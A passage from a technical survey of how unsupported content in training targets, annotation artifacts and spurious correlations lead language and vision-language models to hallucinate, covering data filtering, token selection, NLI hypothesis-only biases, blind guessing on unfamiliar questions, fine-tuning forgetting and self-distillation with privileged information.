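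The generated headlines restored the overlap in English, which suggests the discarded articles were still useful once they had suitable targets. The generated headlines did not help in Japanese, perhaps because too few clean pairs remained to train a good generator.

The entailment figures are biased towards the filtered versions, because the classifiers that selected the training data also scored the outputs. One person checked 109 English headlines from the full version and 109 from the third, and judged 84 and 93 of them truthful, respectively. This difference could be due to chance.

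The experiment also lacks a model trained on a random sample of 2.7 million pairs, which would separate the benefit of cleaner targets from the harm of having fewer pairs. *Are We Building on the Rock?* (2022) includes such a control for models that describe program code. It compares the original data, a filtered version and a random sample of equal size to the filtered version, for three models and four datasets. But its filter removes many kinds of noisy data.

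Other comparisons give only hints. Training on the edited Wizard of Wikipedia conversations produced a more faithful model with about a third of the data, but the editing changed much more than unsupported facts. Llama 2 hallucinated less after training on a hundred cleaned discharge instructions, but the comparison set was the same size. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would involve training one model on the same inputs at several dataset sizes, with and without the unsupported words in the targets, and tracking how quickly it learned the supported words.

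### Training on selected tokens

Papers from 2025 and 2026 report more learning curves and controls, but for broader kinds of selection. In *Prioritizing Image-Related Tokens Enhances Vision-Language Pre-Training*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that only 31.3% of the words in 100 image captions from the web related directly to the image. The rest included details such as the location and price of a house.

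Chen and colleagues trained a text-only model on captions and used it to weight the loss of a second model that could see the images. The weight of each token was one minus the probability that the text-only model gave it, so words that were easy to guess without the picture counted for less. Compared with ordinary training, this raised average scores on tests of image understanding by 19% for a model with a pretrained image encoder and by 8% for one without. The weighted models were ahead at most checkpoints over 5,000 training steps. They also gained more from additional data across training sets of 7 million to 70 million tokens.

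These are real learning curves, but they don't show how much extra training data unsupported words require. The price of a house is hard to guess from the rest of the caption and can't be seen in the photograph, so this method gives it more weight rather than less.

*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (Lee and Hwang, 2026) uses a measure that treats the price differently. For each token, it subtracts the model's loss with the real image from its loss with a blurred one. The difference is high for words like "white" and "standing", which the image makes easier to predict. It should be near zero for a price, which is hard to predict with either image. But it is also near zero for "of", because the model can easily predict that word even when the image is blurred.

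They kept the 70% of examples with the highest average and trained only on the high-scoring tokens within them. LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, did better on every benchmark with 34% fewer training tokens in its smaller version and 79% fewer in its larger one. For the smaller version, they also tested the steps separately:

| Training data | Hallucination rate (MMHal) | General image understanding (MMBench) |
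|---|---|---|
| All examples | 71.3% | 65.5 |
| Random 70% of examples | 74.5% | 56.0 |
| Best 70% of examples | 68.1% | 57.6 |
| Best 70%, selected tokens only | 61.8% | 66.3 |

Choosing better examples reduced hallucination but lowered the general test score by almost eight points, and only token selection made up for that loss. Lee and Hwang did not include a control with randomly chosen tokens. Their method drops unsupported words, such as the price of a house, while Chen and colleagues' method gives them more weight, and both beat ordinary training. Neither improvement can therefore be credited to how the method treats unsupported words.

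Selection methods for text-only models are less relevant to this question. Liu and colleagues, who gave the formula for the gradient's length, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 3,000 mathematical solutions. They masked the fifth of tokens where the model's predictions were most uncertain and the fifth where its predictions had moved furthest from the original ones. Average accuracy rose from 41.0% to 41.7%. Doubling the masked fractions cut accuracy on one competition from 45.7% to 35.0%, so high uncertainty does not show that a token is useless. *T-SHIRT* (2025) estimates that over 20% of the response tokens in instruction datasets are uninformative, but "uninformative" here means not useful for training, rather than unsupported by the input.

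| Source | Material removed or given less weight | Random control of similar size | Isolates unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* | Sentences mentioning earlier scans | No | Mostly, though supported words went too |
| Matsumaru and colleagues | Headlines not entailed by the input | No | Yes, but with less data |
| *Are We Building on the Rock?* | Noisy pairs of code and description | Yes | No |
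| Chen and colleagues | Words easy to guess without the image | No | No |
| Lee and Hwang | Examples and words that the image does not help to predict | For examples only | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Uncertain tokens and tokens with changed predictions | No, the random control masked only 10% of tokens | No |

### What noisy targets still teach

Large gradients on improbable words are often useful. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard loss produces the largest gradients on the words the model gives the least probability, whether those words are errors or facts it hasn't learned. These gradients can damage what the model already knows, but they are also how it learns specialist facts and reasoning steps that its earlier training made unlikely. *ConfPO* (2025), a method for training on people's preferences between responses, concentrates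 on low-confidence tokens because they provide the strongest learning signal.

A model can still learn a lot from targets with unsupported words. The sentence about Michael Dahlquist shows a model how to write dates and how to turn the entry "drummer" into a clause, even if what it says about Silkworm is unsupported. Kang and Hashimoto argue that such examples also help a model learn fluency, so they train on all the data before discarding the examples with the highest loss. The benefit is probably greatest for a model trained from scratch, since a large pretrained model can already write fluent sentences.

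If the rates from the human audits hold for the full datasets, discarding every target with an unsupported phrase would shrink XSum from 226,711 pairs to about 52,000, and WikiBio from 728,321 to about 277,000. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) notes that filtering tends to make summaries more faithful but can make them less informative, and cites Filippova's warning that too little clean data may remain to train a competitive model. In the hospital records described in *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, almost every reference summary contains something unsupported, so a strict filter would leave hardly any data.

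## Links to annotation artifacts and spurious correlations

Annotators' habits also cause problems in classification, where a model chooses a label instead of writing a text. An annotation artifact makes a label too easy to predict, whereas unsupported content makes a target text too hard to predict. The two problems overlap when annotators repeatedly add the same kind of detail to the same kind of input, so that a generator learns a stereotype.

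### Guessing the label without the premise

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, has about 550,000 training pairs. Its premises are captions from Flickr30K, and crowd workers wrote a hypothesis to fit each label. Two 2018 papers, one by Suchin Gururangan and colleagues and the other by Adam Poliak and colleagues, showed that a classifier can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone.

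In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) repeated this hypothesis-only test with ELECTRA-Small, a compact language model. The model reached 89.4% accuracy when trained on both sentences and 61.6% when trained on the hypothesis alone, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

The clues come from workers' shortcuts. For a contradiction, they often just negated the premise, so a boy in a large pool became "Nobody is in a pool". The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training data, always in a contradiction. For an entailed hypothesis, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral one, they added a plausible detail, for example that a man doing tricks on a dirt bike is practising for a competition. The link between negation and contradiction is spurious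 because, as *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out, it does not hold in text that people write under more natural conditions.

Hypotheses written by language models contain even stronger clues to their labels. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models the instructions that SNLI's workers received, along with a third of the premises. Hypothesis-only classifiers then reached 86% accuracy on hypotheses from Mistral 7B, 91% on those from Llama 2 70B and 96% on those from GPT-4, compared with 72% on the human ones. More than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth if the three labels were equally common, contain the phrase "swimming in a pool". These models date from 2023, and newer ones may vary their wording more.

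The neutral label is the most closely linked to text generation because a neutral hypothesis must add something the premise does not support. People and models both drew on a small set of additions. Proebsting and Poliak found that human-written neutral hypotheses often contain words like "tall", "sad" and "winning", and that the models added feelings, intentions and relationships with words like "enjoying", "trying" and "friends". These additions resemble the unwarranted inferences that workers made about the Flickr30K photographs. If an entailment model trained on such data is used to filter training targets, it may treat "friends" as a sign of unsupported content even when the input mentions friends.

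### A test for telltale words

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, call a task a competency problem if no single feature of the input, such as one word, carries information about the label. They hold that all language understanding tasks should meet this condition, so they count every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. For example, "amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but a competent reader also looks for negation or sarcasm, so a classifier that relies on the word alone has not learned the task.

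They explain such correlations with a simple model of annotators. A writer thinks of an unbiased example but, if a certain word appears with one of two labels, discards the example with probability *r* and thinks of another. Among the examples that remain, the word appears with the other label with probability 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, the word has that label two-thirds of the time. Collecting more data in the same way does not change this proportion and only makes the bias easier to detect.

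To test a word, Gardner and colleagues count its occurrences, *n*, and the share of them that have a given label, *p̂*. They compare this with the share *p*₀ expected if the word were uninformative:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

SNLI has three equally common labels, so *p*₀ is 1/3. If a word occurs 900 times, 40% of them in neutral pairs, the numerator is 0.067, the denominator is 0.0157 and *z* is about 4.2. For a single word chosen in advance, this would be very strong evidence of bias. But Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words, so they allowed for chance by setting a stricter threshold, equivalent to a *z* of about 5. At the same 40%, the word would need about 1,230 occurrences to reach it.

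Many common words pass the test with only a slight preference for one label. The two strongest signs of a neutral pair are "for" and "to", probably because workers often added a purpose to the action. Gardner and colleagues then gave single words to ALBERT, a language model fine-tuned on SNLI. On average, the model gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when given one of the 50 words most associated with that label than when given one of the 50 least associated. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

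Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to the claim that all such correlations are spurious. He considers short restaurant reviews in which both "pizza" and "delicious" correlate with positive opinions. The correlation for "pizza" exists only because these reviewers happen to like pizza, and it could reverse with other reviewers, whereas the one for "delicious" comes from the word's meaning. The adjectives and verbs would both be uninformative only if half of the reviews used negation, with sentences like "the pizza wasn't disappointing" as common as "the pizza was delicious". People don't write that way, so the correlation for "delicious" would appear even if annotators had no bias.

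Eisenstein proposes a different, causal criterion. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" should leave the opinion unchanged, so a classifier that changes its answer is relying on a spurious correlation. Replacing "delicious" with "greasy" should change the opinion. Someone who knows the task has to decide which changes should matter, because this cannot be determined from word counts alone. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly argues that the label does depend on many features that others call spurious.

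### Too predictable or not predictable enough

Entropy makes the difference between the two problems precise. If the hypothesis *B* carried no information about the label *Y*, the entropy *H(Y|B)* would be log 3, or about 1.10. Words that correlate with the label lower this entropy, so a classifier can reduce its loss without using the premise. Unsupported content instead raises *H(Y|X)*, the entropy of a generator's target given its whole input.

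| | Artifact in classification | Unsupported content in generation |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "Nobody" in a hypothesis signals a contradiction | The target names Silkworm, but the table doesn't |
| Predictability | The label is too predictable from part of the input | The target is too unpredictable from the whole input |
| Typical loss | Low | High |
| What the model can learn | Which words go with which label | What kind of detail annotators add, and where |
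| Direct test | Hide the premise | Check whether the input entails the target |
| Direct repair | Break the link between word and label | Add the knowledge to the input or remove it from the target |

In both cases, a model can reduce its loss by learning annotators' habits instead of using the evidence in the input. Ordinary test scores can hide this, because the test set usually comes from the same annotators. A classifier gets credit for associating "nobody" with contradiction, and a generator that adds a band name will sometimes match a reference. The overview *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless lists spurious correlations and divergence between source and reference as separate causes of hallucination.

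Gardner and colleagues' condition cannot apply to generation as it stands, because the entry "drummer" in a table ought to make the word "drummer" likely in the sentence. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives a broader definition that fits better. A feature is an artifact if it correlates with the label in the training data but would not in an ideal sample of the task. If ideal targets contain only what the table supports, the habit of naming a band after "drummer" is an artifact in this sense, even though no particular band is predictable. Eisenstein's criterion also applies to generation, since researchers can change a detail of the input that should not matter and see whether the output changes.

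### When additions follow a pattern

In the invented weekday headlines, the day followed no pattern. Suppose instead that a court nearly always publishes its judgments on Thursdays, and that the day is Thursday in 90% of the headlines about it that mention one. The model's confidence in "Thursday" would rise from 0.2 to 0.9 and its loss would fall from 1.61 to 0.11. The article still wouldn't state the day, and one guess in ten would still be wrong, but low confidence would no longer reveal that the model was guessing.

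Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, varied the strength of a spurious correlation. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small language models on biographies of half of them. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. When ρ was 0, some standard detection methods, including measures of the model's uncertainty, could identify hallucinated answers. When ρ was 0.9, most of them failed. Teaching the models to reply "I don't know" about people who weren't in their training data also worked less well as ρ rose, and models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

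Wang and colleagues found a similar tendency in models including GPT-5. They asked factual questions and counted how often the names in a question and an answer occur together in Wikipedia. The more often the names occurred together, the more confident and consistent the models were, even when wrong. The models answered from memory, without a document, so the experiments concern factuality rather than faithfulness. But the results show why an addition that follows a pattern is harder to detect than a random one.

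### Nationalities inferred from names

*When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) applies the kind of test that Eisenstein's criterion calls for to summarization. It takes introductions to Wikipedia biographies that state a person's nationality and changes only the name, replacing it with one from another country. In one case, the French sprinter Antoine Richard became Naoki Tsukahara. The text still described him as a sprinter from France who had won French titles, but BART fine-tuned on XSum generated a summary in which he was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother.

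They sampled 400 altered texts for each pair of countries and counted the summaries that gave the nationality associated with the new name:

| Model, fine-tuned on XSum | Names from the Americas | European names | Asian names | African names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, all parameters | 2.8% | 13.1% | 27.1% | 3.7% |
| BART, small added modules only | 2.1% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 1.4% |
| BART, last layer only | 0.7% | 3.0% | 11.6% | 1.0% |
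| PEGASUS | 0.6% | 1.4% | 4.6% | 1.6% |

The names came from real people with Wikipedia pages, so BART might have memorized their biographies. Ladhak and colleagues repeated the test with names from outside Wikipedia. The rates were 26% for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese names, compared with 4% for German and 2% for French. This suggests that the effect came from the names themselves rather than from memorized facts about particular people.

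They traced the pattern to pretraining. Before fine-tuning, they had each model fill in the country in sentences of the form "[Name] is a citizen of …". BART was right for 71% of Asian names but only 14% of names from the Americas. Across countries, this accuracy had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the rate of invented nationalities. Accuracy may vary because Korean or Vietnamese names point to a single country, whereas a Swahili name could come from Kenya or Tanzania. If so, the names behave much like surnames with a high ρ.

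Fine-tuning still affected how often the association appeared in the summaries. BART invented fewer nationalities after fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail or New York Times articles than on XSum, where most target summaries contain unsupported content. But the countries with the strongest associations still had the highest rates of invented nationalities. Plausibly, the model learned from XSum's journalists to add background about people, and the background itself came from pretraining. The experiment does not prove this, because models trained on the other two datasets also copy more of the article, which leaves less room for additions of any kind. PEGASUS copied longer passages than BART and invented far fewer nationalities, even when trained on XSum.

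In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues found that bias in the fine-tuning data explained unequal treatment of social groups in two classification tasks better than bias from pretraining did. This is compatible with the summarization results, because a classifier can only choose among the labels that its fine-tuning data defines, whereas a summarizer can write any nationality that it associates with a name.

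### Objects that usually appear together

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) tested image captioners trained on COCO and found that between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions, depending on the model, named an object that was not in the image. One caption described a plate of food with broccoli "and a fork", although there was no fork. A language model trained on the captions, without access to the image, ranked "fork" as the most likely next word. Captioners that hallucinated more tended to make errors that this language model would also have made.

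Rohrbach and colleagues also used a version of the data in which the object pairs in the test captions never occur together in training. The share of captions mentioning an object that wasn't in the image rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for one widely used captioner, and from 15.4% to 21.3% for a weaker one. The only model that improved had an object detector that had been trained on the test images.

These errors can arise even when the training captions contain no unsupported content. If people mention forks only when the picture shows them, a captioner can still learn that forks go with plates and rely on this when the visual evidence is unclear. The correlation reflects how people set their tables rather than annotators' background knowledge. Rohrbach and colleagues' measure also can't detect annotators' additions, because it counts an object as present if any of the human captions for the image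 mentions it.

Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, suggest tracing a stereotype in a generated caption to its source by comparing the caption with the human captions for the same image. If the stereotype is missing from the human captions, they attribute it to the captioning system. But this rules out only that image's human captions as the source. A system could learn "grandmother" from captions for other photographs and apply it to an older woman in a photograph whose human captions never use the word.

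More recent models still rely on which objects usually appear together. In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to replace one object in a photograph with an unlikely one, such as putting a bear in place of a skier. They then asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whether various objects were present. Accuracy on an unchanged object fell by 1.8 to 8.1 percentage points when the object it usually appears with was replaced. The models also became less likely to wrongly report absent objects that usually appear with the replaced one, by 10.2 points for Kimi-VL but less than 3 for most others. Editing may have damaged some of the unchanged objects, although Xu and colleagues discarded poor images by hand.

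### Which remedies carry over

Breaking a correlation in the training data works in both settings if someone can identify the correlation. For SNLI, Román Jaimes had a language model edit premises so that the same hypothesis needed a different label, and the words in the hypothesis no longer predicted the label. With these edits in the training data, ELECTRA-Small labelled both versions correctly in 81.0% of edited pairs, up from 63.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary examples fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%.

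Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, did something similar for image captions. They gave the captioner a list of the objects in the image as an extra input, then swapped objects in both the list and the caption, so that a person playing with a dog might become a fork playing with a dog. The list alone reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 10.1% to 6.4%, and the swaps reduced it further to 5.9%, so most of the gain came from giving the model more information about the image. For a second captioner, the list reduced the rate from 9.1% to 7.1%, and the swaps reduced it to 6.2%.

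Other methods target specific associations. *AdvSumm* (2025) trains a model on inputs altered to provoke errors (adversarial training) and reports fewer invented nationalities for Asian names than BART, though slightly more for a few pairs of countries. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) identifies which objects a model tends to mention together, adds objects that are likely but absent from the image to the model's descriptions, and uses the results as examples of what to avoid. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries to remove links between objects and backgrounds from a trained model.

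None of this helps with additions that have no pattern, such as the weekdays in the invented headlines, because they are already perfectly balanced and there is no correlation to break.

Methods that need a list of groups are also hard to transfer. Reweighting can train a classifier to do well on its worst group, such as contradictions without negation, but *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) notes that it requires a group label for every example. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes annotating every possible spurious feature as impractical for the web-scale data behind large vision-language models, which also don't learn to predict one fixed set of labels.

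Filtering by difficulty may even backfire. Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI that other researchers had selected because a classifier's confidence in the right label fluctuated during training. It had far fewer telltale words than a random subset of the same size, partly because this selection leaves out the easiest examples, where "nobody" reveals the label. In generation, the easiest targets are mostly those that the input supports. Discarding them would raise the share of unsupported sentences like the one about Silkworm.

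## Language models trained on answers that exceed what they know or see

When a prompt asks where someone was born and supplies no table or article, any answer goes beyond the input. Annotators expect the model to supply the answer from its parameters, so a mismatch arises when they state a fact that the model did not learn in pretraining. The question determines the answer, and the loss is high only because the model has not learned the connection. This differs from the weekday headlines, where the article does not determine the day however much the model learns. Training can remove the loss on unlearned facts one fact at a time, but it has side effects.

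A different mismatch arises when whoever supplies the target has seen a document or worked solution that the model is not given. Examples include the sentence about Silkworm and reports that refer to earlier scans. In some recent training methods, a copy of the model sees the extra material and supplies the target.

### Blind guesses on unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, asked what a model learns from questions that it cannot answer. Even if it cannot connect a question to its answer, it can lower its loss by learning which answers usually accompany unfamiliar questions. They call the best such prediction an intelligent "blind guess":

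$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target for question $x_i$, and *L* is the loss. With the ordinary loss, the blind guess assigns each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples, just as the headline model assigns each weekday a probability of 0.2. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would use this guess whenever it was given an unfamiliar question after training.

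They tested the prediction by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. A question counted as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the right option little probability. They trained one model on data whose targets were spread evenly over the letters A to D, and another on data in which the targets for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread, while the second model's approached half B and half C.

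They also used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions increasingly gave that reply instead. A third model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned regardless of familiarity, and its use of that reply did not depend on familiarity either. Since the models differed only in their training answers, this is good evidence that the training answers for unfamiliar questions caused the difference.

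The same pattern appeared with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's own answers instead of supplying a target. In one MMLU experiment, a correct answer scored 2 points, and a wrong answer or a refusal scored −3. A random guess therefore averaged 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points, better than a refusal, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When a refusal scored 0, the model increasingly refused.

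In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed a similar guess in small models trained from scratch on invented biographies. The models first learned how common each birthplace or employer was. Their loss then plateaued at the entropy of those values, the lowest loss possible without knowledge of individuals, before they learned facts about particular people. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. Once the models knew individual facts, they made overconfident predictions about people they had never encountered. An actual model's guess can therefore be much less cautious than the ideal one, which is never more confident than the frequencies justify.

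### New facts that displace old ones

Zucchet and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on new people quickly corrupted what the models knew about the old ones. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues had reported a similar effect in pretrained language models. They sorted questions by how reliably a model could already answer them, and found that fine-tuning on facts the model did not know led to more wrong answers.

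Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced this result and looked for its cause. They fine-tuned models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, each on 8,000 questions that the model consistently answered correctly and 8,000 that it never answered correctly. They then tested each model on other questions that it had consistently answered correctly before fine-tuning, and counted wrong answers as hallucinations. Their experiments therefore measure forgetting rather than how often models make up answers about unfamiliar subjects.

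Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy on the test questions peaked at 93% while it was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed high.

| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only, all parameters | – | 95.8% |
| Known and new facts, all parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
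| Known and new facts, feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Known and new facts, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known and new facts, self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of standard training | 91% |

Updating only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, let the model learn the question format but almost none of the new facts. This is useful when the new facts are unwanted. Self-distillation let the model learn the new facts with little forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts for one pass and froze a copy. They then trained the model on all the facts, penalizing predictions that differed from the copy's. The copy received the same questions as the model, with no extra information.

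To find the cause, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Training on a million facts about name-like places reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, but facts about random identifiers never reduced it by more than 4 points. With 10,000 facts, the loss was 10.3 points for name-like places. It fell to 7.2 when an identifier fragment replaced one token of each name, to 3.8 when fragments replaced two, and to 2.1 for fully random identifiers.

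Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Each subject has an internal representation *k*, and each answer has a direction *u* in which it is read out. Learning answer *a* for a new subject *j* changes the score of any answer *y* for an existing subject *h* by

$$\delta_y = \eta \,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}_j \rangle \,\langle k_j,\, k_h \rangle$$

where η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the model represents both as cities. A random identifier has less in common with Milan, so learning its country does less damage.

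They regard this as evidence against the behavioural explanation that fine-tuning teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows, because both kinds of place gave the model the same practice at answering unknown questions, but only one caused much forgetting. However, all the test questions were about facts the model had known well, so the experiment provides little evidence about questions it could never answer, where Kang and colleagues found blind guessing. Forgetting and blind guessing are compatible effects. A model could also learn to guess only about strings that look like identifiers.

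The damage was smaller with more ordinary data. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, its accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 points below its starting level. With self-distillation, accuracy ended 1.7 points below the peak and 3.1 points above its starting level.

### Training on the model's own text

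If training on unfamiliar facts harms a model, it might learn more from its own text than from better texts written by people. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this with biographies, plots of books and films, and explanations of medical terms. The gold data were human-written texts, mostly from Wikipedia. For the model-generated data, each model wrote ten texts per subject, and a program split them into individual claims.

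The researchers filtered these claims in two ways. One filter kept claims that an entailment model found to be supported by the gold document. The other used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They treat the probe's output as the model's own judgement of what is factual, although they trained the probe on claims about other subjects that the entailment model had labelled. They also made a third version with randomly chosen claims. A language model then combined the selected claims into new training texts, with the same number of claims per text in every version.

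The table gives the percentage of claims in each fine-tuned model's output that the gold documents supported.

| Subject and model | No fine-tuning | Gold texts | Own text, random claims | Own text, document filter | Own text, probe filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Mistral 7B | 29.6 | 54.9 | 53.4 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| Biographies, Gemma 7B | 25.5 | 36.2 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
| Biographies, Llama 2 7B | 31.6 | 32.9 | 42.2 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
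| Plots, Mistral 7B | 13.6 | 34.4 | 52.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Plots, Gemma 7B | 28.7 | 21.4 | 34.5 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Plots, Llama 2 7B | 47.4 | 25.8 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Medical terms, Mistral 7B | 34.6 | 56.8 | 41.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Medical terms, Gemma 7B | 43.6 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| Medical terms, Llama 2 7B | 33.2 | 48.9 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 65.1 |

Models trained on probe-filtered text were more factual than models trained on gold text in all nine cases, by 12 to 36 points. They were usually more factual than models trained on document-filtered text as well, even though the claims in the probe-filtered text were less accurate. On plots, two of the models became less factual after fine-tuning on gold text. Training on random claims from a model's own text, many of them false, worked better than training on gold text in six of the nine cases.

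The likely explanation is that the gold texts contain facts the models did not know, so training on them leads the models to make claims about unfamiliar subjects. The probe filter generally helped most with the subjects that web text mentions least. But the comparison was imperfect. The gold data had one text per subject instead of ten, and the researchers trained on it for ten times as many steps, which may have led the models to learn more of the unfamiliar facts.

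All the fine-tuned versions became more accurate but gave less detail. After training on probe-filtered text, Mistral made about 10 claims per biography, down from 63, and declined to answer in 29% of cases. The figures after training on gold text were similar, so brevity and refusals do not explain the difference between the two versions. Claims that only the probe accepted tended to be shorter than those that only the document filter accepted, which suggests that the models learned partly to make less specific claims.

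### Familiar facts and supported facts

These experiments concern facts about the world, and none tested whether a model stays within a document or table it is given. A model's input can fully support a fact that is unfamiliar to the model. If a table gives the birthplace of an obscure drummer, the model can copy it without having seen the name before. The probe might reject that birthplace in a training target because it is unfamiliar to the model, yet keep Silkworm in the sentence about Michael Dahlquist because that fact is familiar. Both decisions would be wrong for generation from a table.

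Training a model to rely on its own knowledge could make it less faithful to inputs that contradict that knowledge, such as the document that places the Olympics in Cape Town. The factuality experiments do not show whether this happens.

The blind guess seems more likely to carry over, with the model guessing when its input lacks the relevant information, as it does when a question is unfamiliar. The radiology model trained with earlier scans is consistent with this. When it was not given those scans, it mentioned changes over time less often than the model trained on single images. But Kang and colleagues varied the model's knowledge rather than the contents of its prompt.

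### A teacher that has seen the solution

Some training methods withhold information from the model on purpose. Privileged information is material available during training but not in use, such as the worked solution to a mathematics problem. In on-policy self-distillation, a copy of the model that sees the solution supervises a copy that does not. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review this method, on which researchers have published more than two hundred works. In its original form, it works as follows:

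1. The student, which is the copy being trained, receives a problem and writes an attempt at an answer.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, receives the problem, the reference solution and the student's attempt. It writes nothing itself. At each position in the attempt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token.
3. The training program compares the teacher's probabilities $p_T$ with the student's probabilities $p_S$ at each position, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

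$$D_n = \sum_v p_T(v) \log \frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

4. The program averages these values over the attempt and changes the student's parameters to reduce the average.

The program also caps the contribution of each token in the vocabulary so that a few tokens cannot dominate. Without the cap, the gradient for a token's score is $p_S(v) - p_T(v)$, the same as in ordinary training except that the teacher's probabilities replace the one-hot target.

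The student never has to reproduce the reference solution, but the solution affects every probability the teacher assigns. Suppose the student assigns "wait" a probability of 0.10 after a doubtful step. The teacher assigns it only 0.02, because the reference solution shows that the step is correct. The update makes the student less likely to stop and check, even though nothing in the problem gives it less reason to do so.

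The student also cannot match the teacher exactly. Where different hidden solutions would lead to different next tokens, the student can at best average the teacher's predictions over those solutions, as the headline model averages over weekdays. Robert and Qader cite work that describes the teacher's signal as the pointwise mutual information between a token and the hidden solution. This quantity is the single-token counterpart of *I(Y;K|X)*, the extra loss from the annotator's hidden knowledge.

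### Students that cite a missing solution

The most visible symptom is a student model that refers to a solution it does not have. In an example from *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), a trained model must decide whether a sample mean is within one dollar of the population mean. Its response assumes that the sample has nine prices because "the reference solution uses 9 values", then questions its own calculation on the grounds that the reference solution has the answer "No". The prompt contained no reference solution. The paper calls this privileged information leakage. The invented solution closely resembles the earlier scans that radiology models mention without having seen them.

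Such references seem to be uncommon. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) counted completions that explicitly mentioned an unavailable solution, answer key, hint or other guidance. After standard self-distillation, 3.0% of completions on training problems and 2.2% on held-out problems did so. With PS-OPSD, a version that emphasizes the structure of problem-solving over full solution traces, the rates were 0.5% and 0.4%. The similar rates on training and held-out problems suggest that the student had learned a general habit, not just memorized solutions.

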